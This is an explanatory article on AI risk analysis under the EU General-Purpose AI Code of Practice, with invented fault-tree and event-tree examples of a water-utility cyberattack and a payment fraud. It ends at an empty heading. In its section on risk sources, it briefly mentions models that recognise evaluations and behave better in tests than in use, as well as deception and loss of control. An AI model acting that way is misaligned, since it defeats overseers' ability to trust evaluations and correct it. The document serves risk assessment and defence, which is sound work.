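# Risk analysis for AI systems: tracing the sources and pathways of harm and estimating the level of risk

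## What risk analysis is and where the EU Code of Practice requires it

Risk analysis for artificial intelligence (AI) means tracing the steps by which an AI system could cause harm and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Many of the methods come from older fields, especially nuclear engineering and computer security. In the European Union (EU), the main guide to what such an analysis should contain is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for the companies that supply the most capable models.

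An invented case shows how much lies between a capability and a risk. Suppose that a language model, in a laboratory test, finds a serious flaw in a water utility's software in 6 of 10 attempts. That figure describes what the model can do. Before anybody loses their water supply, somebody must want to attack the utility, obtain the model's help despite its safeguards, and turn the flaw into an outage before the staff repair it. If 20 groups a year try, one in 10 gets past the safeguards, 6 in 10 of those find a flaw and one in 20 of those causes an outage, the expected number of outages is 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.06 a year, or roughly one in 17 years. If an outage typically cuts off 50,000 people for two days, the analyst has both a likelihood and a severity. Now let the utility repair its flaws faster, so that only one in 100 leads to an outage. The expected number falls to 0.012 a year,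 although the model scores exactly what it scored before. (Some of these groups might also have succeeded without the model, so even the 0.06 overstates what the model adds.)

### Definitions of risk

The usual way to organise this kind of reasoning comes from two American engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet consisting of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of such lines:

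R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In the water case, one triplet would be a criminal group stopping the pumps, a probability of about 0.06 in a year, and 50,000 people without water for two days. A scenario with a different intruder, or one where the water is contaminated rather than cut off, would need its own triplet.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the popular formula "probability times consequence". An accident that kills 10 people with a probability of one in 10 a year and one that kills 100,000 with a probability of one in 100,000 have the same product, one expected death a year, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a "risk curve", which shows the probability of harm at or above each level of severity. To draw it, the analyst orders the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. If the 0.06 divides into 0.05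 for outages of about a day, 0.009 for a week and 0.001 for a month, the probability of an outage is 0.001 for at least a month, 0.01 for at least a week and 0.06 for at least a day.

They also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In their notation, a hazard is the same set without the probabilities, ⟨sᵢ, xᵢ⟩. A list of dangerous things that a model can do, with the damage each might lead to, is a hazard in this sense and becomes a statement of risk only when probabilities are added.

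Filling in that column takes care, because nobody can count how often an unprecedented event happens. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To define the scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this view, analysts can use probabilities even when data are scarce, but the scarcity gives them reason to ask whose belief a number represents and what that person knew.

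The AI Act, the EU regulation behind the Code, defines risk in *Article 3* as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. This is compatible with the set of triplets, because a combination need not be a product. The article doesn't define probability or severity, so analysts have to choose their own measures.

Systemic risk is much narrower. Article 3(65) limits the term to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the companies that build on it and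 to their customers. Capabilities count as high-impact when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. On a plain reading, the definition excludes even a serious danger if much weaker models pose it to the same degree.

### Origins of the field

The calculations used in risk analysis came from nuclear reactor safety. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study that estimated alarming consequences for a worst-case reactor accident but gave no credible probability of one. Some experts refused to give a number at all, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, was the first full-scope attempt to supply the missing probability. A team of more than 50, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,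 worked for three years with fault trees, diagrams that start from an unwanted event and trace back the combinations of failures that could produce it. A review panel praised the method in 1978 but found that the team had underestimated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. The accident rescued the method, according to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The 1975 study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident.

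Computer security extended risk analysis to intelligent attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes STRIDE and PASTA, two methods that help analysts break an attacker's behaviour into steps, and ATT&CK, a framework from the research organisation MITRE that describes how real attacks unfold. In Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the analyst estimates how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses would be, each as a numerical range. The analyst then combines the three by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each input to obtain a distribution of results. Security specialists designed these tools for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that the tools are adequate for AI systems that act on their own or improve within months.

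Work on catastrophic AI risk began with philosophical and technical arguments that sufficiently capable systems could cause very large or irreversible harm. Later authors turned these arguments into more concrete accounts of who might misuse a model, or how people might lose control of one. Most of this literature is still qualitative, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and it offers few ways to compare scenarios. It therefore gives policymakers limited help in choosing between safeguards.

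Combining the three is difficult. Classical reactor analysis works because engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, whereas a general-purpose model operates in settings that nobody has listed. The AI literature describes many scenarios but gives few numerical estimates for them. Many researchers are now trying to apply the nuclear engineers' methods to AI, where there is far less data.

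### Who follows the Code and what it covers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act does not specify how to carry out the assessment, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a method. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

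Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A further company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list and had announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Signing does not mean that the chapter applies to a company, since only a small number of providers have models in the systemic-risk class. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs drafted it on the assumption that there would be 5 to 15 such providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier.

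Companies that do not sign the Code are still subject to Article 55 and must show by other means that they comply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. However, the Code's stated objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the safer reading is that signing makes compliance easier to show but does not prove it.

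The chapter covers models but not AI systems, the products built around them. Even so, signatories recognise that they should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the architecture of the surrounding system, the software into which others may integrate the model, and the computing power available when it runs. When they test a model, they should give it tools and supporting software equivalent to those it is likely to have in use. If they sell products based on their own model, they should also monitor the model inside those products. Jackson and colleagues go further and analyse the whole system, arguing that this is what most risk modelling would in fact assess. The water case supports their approach, because a model that can only write text poses different risks from one that can also run programs on a network, even if their weights (the numerical values that training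 produces) are identical.

### From identification to acceptance

The full procedure in the Code is called "systemic risk assessment" and has three stages: signatories identify the risks (Commitment 2), analyse them (Commitment 3) and determine whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). "Risk analysis" in the Code means only the second stage. Kaplan and Garrick's wider sense of the term also includes asking what can go wrong, which is part of identification in the Code. Signatories go through the full procedure at least before they place a model on the market, and carry out lighter evaluations throughout its life.

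To identify risks, a signatory draws up a list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines the nature of each candidate, for example whether the harm could outpace countermeasures, set off other risks or prove irreversible, and whether a handful of people could bring it about. It also looks at the sources of the risk, such as the model's capabilities and the tools it can reach. Whatever this exercise yields, four specified systemic risks are always on the list:

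- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance because it lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they can do.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
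- Harmful manipulation, where a model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, by persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

For each risk on the list, the signatory develops scenarios that describe how the risk might cause harm. The analysis of each risk then has five elements.

Model-independent information is any relevant information that does not depend on the particular model, such as research literature, records of past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. For the water utility, it would include how often criminals attack such plants and how quickly staff normally repair flaws. Model evaluations test the model itself, and the information already collected should shape their design. For example, there is little point in testing whether a model can defeat a type of control system that no utility uses.

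Risk modelling connects the two. Samwald and colleagues define it as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a systemic risk might materialise. They note that many people call this "threat modelling", but avoid the phrase "because the term 'threat modelling' has a specific meaning in cybersecurity". In the strict cybersecurity sense, a threat model includes an adversary, a target and a route to it. "Risk modelling" is broader and suits the Code's list of risks better, since people can lose control of a model without an attacker, and the CBRN entry includes accidents.

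Risk estimation assigns a probability and a severity to the result, in words or numbers. Post-market monitoring runs alongside the other four elements once the model is on sale. User feedback, reports of misuse and outside researchers' findings show whether earlier assumptions still hold. This evidence may require the signatory to update its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models.

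Risk modelling and evaluations influence each other. Evaluators have to match the skill of the misuse actors described in a scenario when drawing out the model's abilities. CSET adds that the findings of risk modelling should inform the design of evaluations. If the pathway for the water utility turns out to depend mainly on whether an intruder can remain unnoticed, the evaluators need to test that step instead of flaw-finding. The Code allows for this by stating that the five elements may overlap and that signatories may need to repeat them "recursively".

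After estimating the risks, the signatory compares each risk, and the overall risk, with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance, usually tiers of model capability. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. The signatory decides how much risk is acceptable, but must justify its decision in writing. According to CSET, setting the criteria in advance prevents a provider from quietly relaxing them just before a release. This protection is limited, because signatories may revise the framework that contains the criteria if they record what they changed and why.

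If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safety or security measures, and repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance before proceeding.

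## Sources of risk: capabilities, propensities, affordances and context

A risk source is a factor that might give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with others. In Appendix 1.3 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues list 37 of them: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and features of a model's surroundings. Signatories use the list when identifying systemic risks. The list is "non-exhaustive", so a company cannot conclude that a model is safe just by checking all 37 sources. The sources are also only "potential", so a model to which many of them apply is not necessarily dangerous.

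Capabilities are what a model can do. Some are plainly hazardous, such as skill in attacking computer systems. Others are ordinary selling points, such as long-term planning, using software tools and handling images and sound as well as text. Self-reasoning, which includes the ability to recognise an evaluation, is a less obvious source of risk. A model that can do this might behave better in tests than in use, which would make its other results harder to trust.

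Propensities are a model's tendencies. The Code lists deception as both a capability and a propensity, because a model may be able to deceive without being inclined to. For example, it could write convincing lies for a character in a novel and never mislead its user. Another propensity is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Propensities matter most when nobody intends any harm, because in cases of misuse a human supplies the intention.

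Affordances are what the model's setting lets it do. They include access to tools (the ability to use them is a capability), computing power and the degree of human oversight. The same part of the appendix covers weak protection, such as when an attacker can remove a model's guardrails (the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests) or steal its weights.

The appendix groups contextual factors with affordances, but separating them is useful because a provider can withdraw a tool more easily than it can change the world around the model. Contextual factors include the number of users, the vulnerability of the social or natural environment, and the balance between offence and defence. That balance depends partly on how many malicious actors there are, how capable they are and how much they want to cause harm.

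### The same capability in different settings

The invented water utility shows how much these other sources matter. Suppose that the model in the original case could run programs, and that without tools it would find a flaw in only 1 of 10 attempts. The table shows how the expected number of outages changes with the setting.

| Setting | Groups trying per year | Share past safeguards | Share finding a flaw | Share of flaws causing an outage | Expected outages per year |
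|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| No tools | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Few motivated attackers | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Strong defender | 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| Weak defender | 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No safeguards | 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Weak defender, no safeguards | 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 |

The model has the same weights in every row, yet the result varies by a factor of 1,000. If nobody wanted to attack the utility, the expected number of deliberate outages would be zero however skilled the model was. A weak defender and missing safeguards each multiply the original figure by 10 and together multiply it by 100, which an analyst who rated the two sources separately could easily miss. The row without tools shows why the Code calls for evaluators to supply them. Leaving them out would understate the model's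 success rate by a factor of six.

The same skill can even reduce the risk. If the utility's staff use the model to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, fewer flaws will lead to an outage. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that cyber capabilities can strengthen defences as well as attacks, but still treats them as hazards. Other hazards are unrelated to a model's capabilities. Energy-intensive data centres are one example, and how much they harm the climate depends on where their electricity comes from.

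Capabilities are still a reasonable place to begin, because a provider can test them before release. After release, the number of attackers may rise and defences may weaken, and a provider that has published the weights cannot take them back.

### Which risks count as systemic

Signatories use Appendix 1.2 to decide which candidate risks are systemic. Its three essential characteristics repeat the legal definition of systemic risk. Four of its six contributing characteristics describe how the harm unfolds: speed, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact, where a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm. The other two are dependence on capability, where the risk grows as models improve or appears only in the most capable models, and dependence on reach, where the risk grows with the model's reach.

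A wave of attacks on water utilities and a gradual decline in mental health among people who rely on chatbots could both turn out to be systemic risks. The attacks could be fast and asymmetric, since a small group might hit many utilities before their staff could react. The loss of water could also disrupt hospitals. The decline in mental health would be slow and wouldn't need a malicious group, but it would depend heavily on how many people the chatbots reach and might be hard to reverse.

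The Code does not weight the contributing characteristics or specify how many a risk must have. In cases of doubt, signatories are to interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm and the legal definition of systemic risk. This leaves them considerable discretion, though the essential characteristics limit it. For example, an explosion at a single factory might be sudden and irreversible, but it would not qualify as a systemic risk if the harm could not spread along the value chain.

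The characteristics of a risk also affect the later analysis. If a risk is asymmetric, the behaviour of typical users is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because one misuse can be catastrophic even if a million other conversations are harmless. Monitoring after release offers little protection against a fast risk unless the provider can act on a warning in time.

### Harm from incompetence

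A model can also cause harm by performing a task badly. The propensities listed in the Code include unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and a tendency to "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact. The contextual factors include inappropriate use, such as giving a model a task it cannot do.

Small error rates can matter a great deal when a model has many users. Suppose that 1,000 water utilities each ask a model 10 questions a day about treatment settings. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and staff overlook one such error in 100, a dangerous error gets through every 10 days on average. With only 10 utilities, one would get through every 1,000 days on average.

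The Code treats unreliability as a source of a risk that must be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though weaker models hallucinate too. One way to reconcile these is that people trust more capable models with more consequential work, where errors may be rarer but do more damage.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) advise analysts to look for harmful successes, where a system succeeds at something people do not want, as well as failures at tasks people do want done. Standard measures such as accuracy capture many of the failures. Harmful successes are harder to predict, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect them to cause the larger harms. They also warn that strengths and weaknesses can combine to cause harm, because AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one. For example, a system that plans well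 but does not understand the side effects of its plans may competently carry out an unsafe one.

### Searching by aspect

This advice is part of a broader method that Wisakanto and colleagues call aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Many assessments start from familiar scenarios, such as a terrorist asking for help with a weapon, and may never get beyond them. The method starts instead from what an AI system needs in order to perceive, process, act within and affect its environment. It sorts the answers into four categories:

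- Capabilities, such as reasoning, autonomy and the use of tools.
- Domain knowledge in high-risk fields, such as software engineering or the life sciences.
- Affordances, including access controls, resources, speed and the way in which the developer releases the system.
- Impact domains, where harm ultimately occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

Each category divides into groups, and each group into individual aspects. Clusters of hazards and individual hazards come below the aspects, and assessors add to both for the system they are assessing.

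The assessor raises one aspect at a time to the highest level plausible for the system, holding the others constant, to find the point at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. For the water utility, the assessor might leave the model's planning and access unchanged and raise its knowledge of treatment plants from a student's to an engineer's. If this would let an intruder contaminate the water as well as cut it off, the assessor has found a threshold worth testing for.

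The next step is to examine aspects in pairs. Some dangers need three or more aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system, which together could allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would permit. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, as the Code's 37 sources alone form 666 pairs and 7,770 groups of three. For larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend collecting known and imagined threats.

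They accept less depth in exchange for this breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for a search, whose main purpose is to avoid overlooking something important. For estimating the probability of a particular attack, a detailed study of one route will usually be more informative.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin starts from risks that people already discuss and describes each along seven dimensions. The table applies them to cyber offence.

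| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Chin's answer for cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate or unintended harm | Intentional |
| Competency | A model's success or its failure | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the cause | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders too | Internalised |
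| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

The entity is variable because AI agents could in theory carry out an attack without human involvement. The answers also help identify safeguards, such as checks on who the customers are when the risk comes from deliberate misuse, or capability evaluations when it comes from a competent model.

Some of Chin's classifications are questionable. Chin classes the reach of cyber offence as internalised, but 50,000 people who lose their water supply have no part in the attack. Classing the reach as external would add other measures, such as an assessment of the impact on third parties. Chin is also inconsistent about gradual loss of control. The main discussion describes its competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". The dimensions are subjective, as Chin acknowledges,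 so they are more useful as questions for analysts to debate than as fixed labels.

### Overlap and gaps

Lists of this kind overlap, and nobody can prove that one is complete. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks compiled from other lists, supports both criticisms. Its March 2026 edition has 1,725 entries from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The first version had over 700, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. The classification also grew, from 23 subdomains (AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024) to 24 (AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

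The 1,725 entries overlap because they include both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and narrower risks within them. Slattery and colleagues also found that authors use the same term for different problems. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

When analysts are searching for hazards, overlap between categories wastes only a little time, because they may find the same hazard twice. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that fewer hazards are missed. But analysts need to merge duplicates before estimating total risk, since counting the same harm twice makes the estimate too high.

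Incompleteness is the more serious problem, and no method removes it, but a structured list at least shows where its compilers have not looked. Jackson and colleagues make this point when they contrast the aspect-based method with approaches that sample from scenarios chosen in advance. Chin's dimensions make one such gap easy to see: none of the six risks Chin examines arises solely from a model's incompetence. Comparing two structures can also reveal gaps. The four categories of Wisakanto and colleagues omit propensities, which are a whole class in the Code, while the Code's list of sources has no general class for domain knowledge.

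Slattery and colleagues sorted the repository's entries in a similar way, by cause and by type of harm. They found that only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems themselves. These figures measure how much attention a subject has received, not how dangerous it is, but an analyst can use them to identify the subjects that existing lists are least likely to have covered well.

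This defence is limited because a classification reveals gaps only along the dimensions its designers chose. Slattery and colleagues classify causes partly by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, and they coded 21% of the risks as "other", either because the source was unclear or because the harm came from people and AI acting together. Such a large remainder suggests that the categories need work. Wisakanto and colleagues add that ready-made categories can anchor assessors and make unusual risks harder to imagine. Under their method, assessors must write down why they think they have searched each aspect enough before moving on, so another analyst can challenge their reasons as well as their list of risks.

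## Threat models and scenarios: tracing the steps from source to harm

Risk scenarios show the order in which things would have to go wrong, which a list of risk sources does not. An analyst takes a risk domain, such as cyber offence, and writes a few scenarios within it, each a concrete account of how harm could come about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this scenario building. The analyst sets out plausible initiating events, the steps that follow and the logical links between them.

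A published scenario can be quite short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Meta's safety framework. The scenario names an outcome, the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. It then describes an attack that would produce it and gives examples of the model capabilities that would make the attack possible. Of the 12 developers whose frameworks the paper assessed, only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

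Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios rarely cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. For example, an account that ends when the attacker enters the network does not show whether the intrusion harms anyone.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Any risk domain contains far more scenarios than anybody can model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario by three aspects: the actor who carries out the attack, the target that suffers the harm, and the vector, or type of attack. It takes the values for each aspect from existing lists where possible, so that other teams can repeat the exercise.

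For actors, they use the operational capacity (OC) scale from the research organisation RAND. It ranks operations from OC1, attempts by hobbyist hackers, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states. An "OC3 actor" is one that can manage operations up to OC3. For targets, they start from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, such as health care and energy. For vectors, they start from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, whose categories include malicious software and phishing, where attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money.

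Combining these lists gives 560 possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues do not show the calculation, but the total matches five classes of attacker multiplied by the 16 sectors on the American list and seven types of attack.

The analyst then removes implausible combinations, since hobbyists, for example, do not usually attack well-guarded defence targets. The analyst also gives priority to attacks that, according to historical data, criminals already carry out often. Finally, the analyst considers how AI might help attackers, whether by making them more capable, letting them attack more often, or enabling an attack that nobody could previously carry out.

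Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They considered also describing scenarios by the attacker's intent and the target's defences, but decided that the other aspects largely determine both. They also merged sectors with similar weaknesses and appeal to attackers into four groups, which alone would reduce 560 combinations to 140. After removing near-duplicates and refining the list with four cybersecurity experts, they had nine scenarios.

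| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deceptive messages and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion using purchased passwords |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and software that steals information |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic |
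| OC3 | Small companies with money or valuable data | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies with money or valuable data | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial controls |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to foreign states | Espionage |

The paired rows for small and large targets test whether AI lets the same attackers attack bigger, better-defended victims. The nine scenarios cover every class of attacker but cover targets unevenly. Six concern organisations with money or data, and none concerns transport or emergency services, although these formed one of the four groups.

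Murray and colleagues pruned their list to scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it means the nine scenarios cannot be used to estimate how common such a difference is across cyberattacks in general.

Relying on history creates a different bias, towards familiar attacks. Experts suggested to Murray and colleagues that AI might lead to entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with a self-spreading program. The team acknowledges the bias but defends its selection because the estimates look only 12 months ahead, a period in which novel attacks probably account for a small part of the risk. That defence is weaker for a model that will be on the market for several years, unless the provider repeats the selection regularly. As a partial remedy, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*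 (2025) proposes drawing scenarios from open-ended red-teaming as well as from the literature. Red-team testers try to provoke harmful behaviour and may find a route that no criminal has yet used.

### How little the Code prescribes

The Code leaves nearly all of these choices to the signatory. Measure 2.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a single sentence saying that signatories are to develop "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail, for each systemic risk they have identified. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment. It defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk might materialise, which adds very little. The measure does not mention actors, targets or vectors, and a signatory could write just one scenario for a risk if it could defend that choice.

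Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, is slightly more demanding. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2 and take into account the information gathered while identifying and analysing the risk. But the measure does not name any methods, so a signatory that never draws a fault tree or assigns a probability to a step is not in breach for that reason alone.

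There is a case for this freedom, because a rule written for cyber offence would suit loss of control badly and, under the Code's recitals, the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. But it also lets two signatories analyse the same risk with scenarios so different that nobody can compare the results.

The scenarios also affect how much work a signatory has to do. A signatory need not commission external evaluations for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a reference model. One requirement is that the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, which is easier to meet if the scenarios are vague. "A criminal uses the model to attack a company" would fit almost any two models, whereas a scenario in which an OC3 group attacks small companies would show a difference if the new model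 enabled the group to attack large companies too. Other requirements limit the scope for abuse, because the new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk.

### Tracing a payment fraud forwards

An invented case of payment fraud shows how an analyst traces the steps within a scenario. A small criminal group uses one AI model to write messages and another to imitate voices, hoping that a company employee will send money to an account it controls. This resembles the OC1 row in the table above. The group has to complete four steps, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

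1. Choose a victim, meaning a company and an employee who can make payments (0.50).
2. Gain the employee's trust (0.40).
3. Obtain a transfer (0.10).
4. Cash out, by moving the money beyond the bank's reach (0.50).

An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the beginning of an attempt, and follows what could happen next. At each step the tree branches into success and failure, and each path ends in an outcome. The table shows the outcomes of 1,000 attempts.

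| Outcome | Attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The group finds no suitable victim | 500 | None |
| The employee is not convinced | 300 | A little lost time |
| The employee is convinced, but no transfer takes place | 180 | An internal investigation |
| A transfer takes place, but the bank recovers the money | 10 | A temporary loss |
| The group keeps the money | 10 | A permanent loss |

The chance that an attempt succeeds completely is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01. Estimating the yearly loss would require the number of attempts and the sum stolen in each. The tree also shows partial outcomes, such as the half of all transfers in which the bank recovers the money. An analyst who counted only completed frauds would miss these cases, even though they cause some harm and are useful warnings.

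### Tracing it backwards

In a fault tree for the same case, the unwanted event at the top is that the group keeps the money, and the analyst asks what must have happened for this to be possible. All four steps are necessary, so they meet at an AND gate. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the inputs, each given the earlier ones, the gate multiplies them:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Gaining trust is different because the group has two ways of doing it. A written message succeeds with a probability of 0.25 and a voice call with a probability of 0.20. The group can try both, and one success is enough, so the two routes meet at an OR gate. The easiest way to calculate the result is to find the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one:

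P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability that the employee resists both approaches is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the probability that the group gains the employee's trust is 0.40. Adding the two approaches' probabilities of success would give 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both approaches would have worked.

The OR formula assumes that the routes are independent. If every employee who would believe the call would also believe the message, the call adds nothing and the probability is only 0.25. Murray and colleagues place parts of fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network, which can represent such dependence. They also use a CHOICE gate when taking one route prevents an attacker from taking another. If a failed message put the employee on guard and ruled out a call, the group would have to choose between them, and the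 message would give it the better chance of success, 0.25.

Fault trees also show which combinations of events are enough to cause the harm. Engineers call such a combination a cut set. A cut set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its events is removed. (In a reactor the events are failures, but in a threat model they are the attacker's successes.) The fraud has two minimal cut sets:

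- {choose a victim, convince by message, obtain a transfer, cash out}
- {choose a victim, convince by voice call, obtain a transfer, cash out}

Both routes require obtaining a transfer, so a safeguard that reliably prevented that step would stop the fraud either way. A safeguard that stopped only voice calls would still allow fraud by message.

Cut sets can also lead to an arithmetic mistake. The message route has a total probability of 0.00625 and the call route 0.005. Combining these totals through an OR gate gives about 0.0112 instead of 0.01, because the calculation treats the group as having two separate chances at the steps the routes share. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps directly.

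According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, analysts in nuclear power and aviation use both kinds of tree because the two together cover large parts of the possible paths to harm. In the fraud case, the event tree showed the recovered transfers, and the fault tree the group's two ways of gaining trust.

### The bottleneck and the safeguard

The transfer is the step least likely to succeed, at one time in 10. Because the probabilities in the chain are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the result, so a safeguard at the transfer is not automatically worth more than one elsewhere. The low figure matters because it leaves an attacker the most room to improve.

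| Step | Probability | Increase in fraud if the step always succeeded | A safeguard that acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | 0.50 | 2 times | Publishing less about who approves payments |
| Gain trust | 0.40 | 2.5 times | Limits on imitating real people's voices |
| Obtain a transfer | 0.10 | 10 times | Calling the supposed payee back on a known number |
| Cash out | 0.50 | 2 times | Faster freezing of suspicious payments |

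However persuasive AI becomes, improving the trust step alone cannot increase successful fraud by more than 2.5 times. If AI also helped the group get past the company's payment checks, the increase could be much larger. Murray and colleagues use similar reasoning to decide where to spend their experts' time. In their cyber models, they don't estimate how AI changes a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because there is little room for improvement.

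Suppose the call-back rule reduces the chance of a transfer from 0.10 to 0.02. Successful frauds then fall from 10 to 2 per 1,000 attempts. If the AI provider instead prevented every imitation of a real voice, the message route would remain and successes would fall only to 6.25 per 1,000. The more effective safeguard in this example is one the provider does not control. To rely on it, the provider needs evidence that companies actually call back, since an employee who trusts the caller may not bother.

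In this comparison, the bottleneck is the least likely step. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose study of AI in cyberattacks supplied the list of vectors, define it by cost instead. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because they think it applies to more kinds of risk, but they consider the two approaches complementary.

### Attack-stage taxonomies

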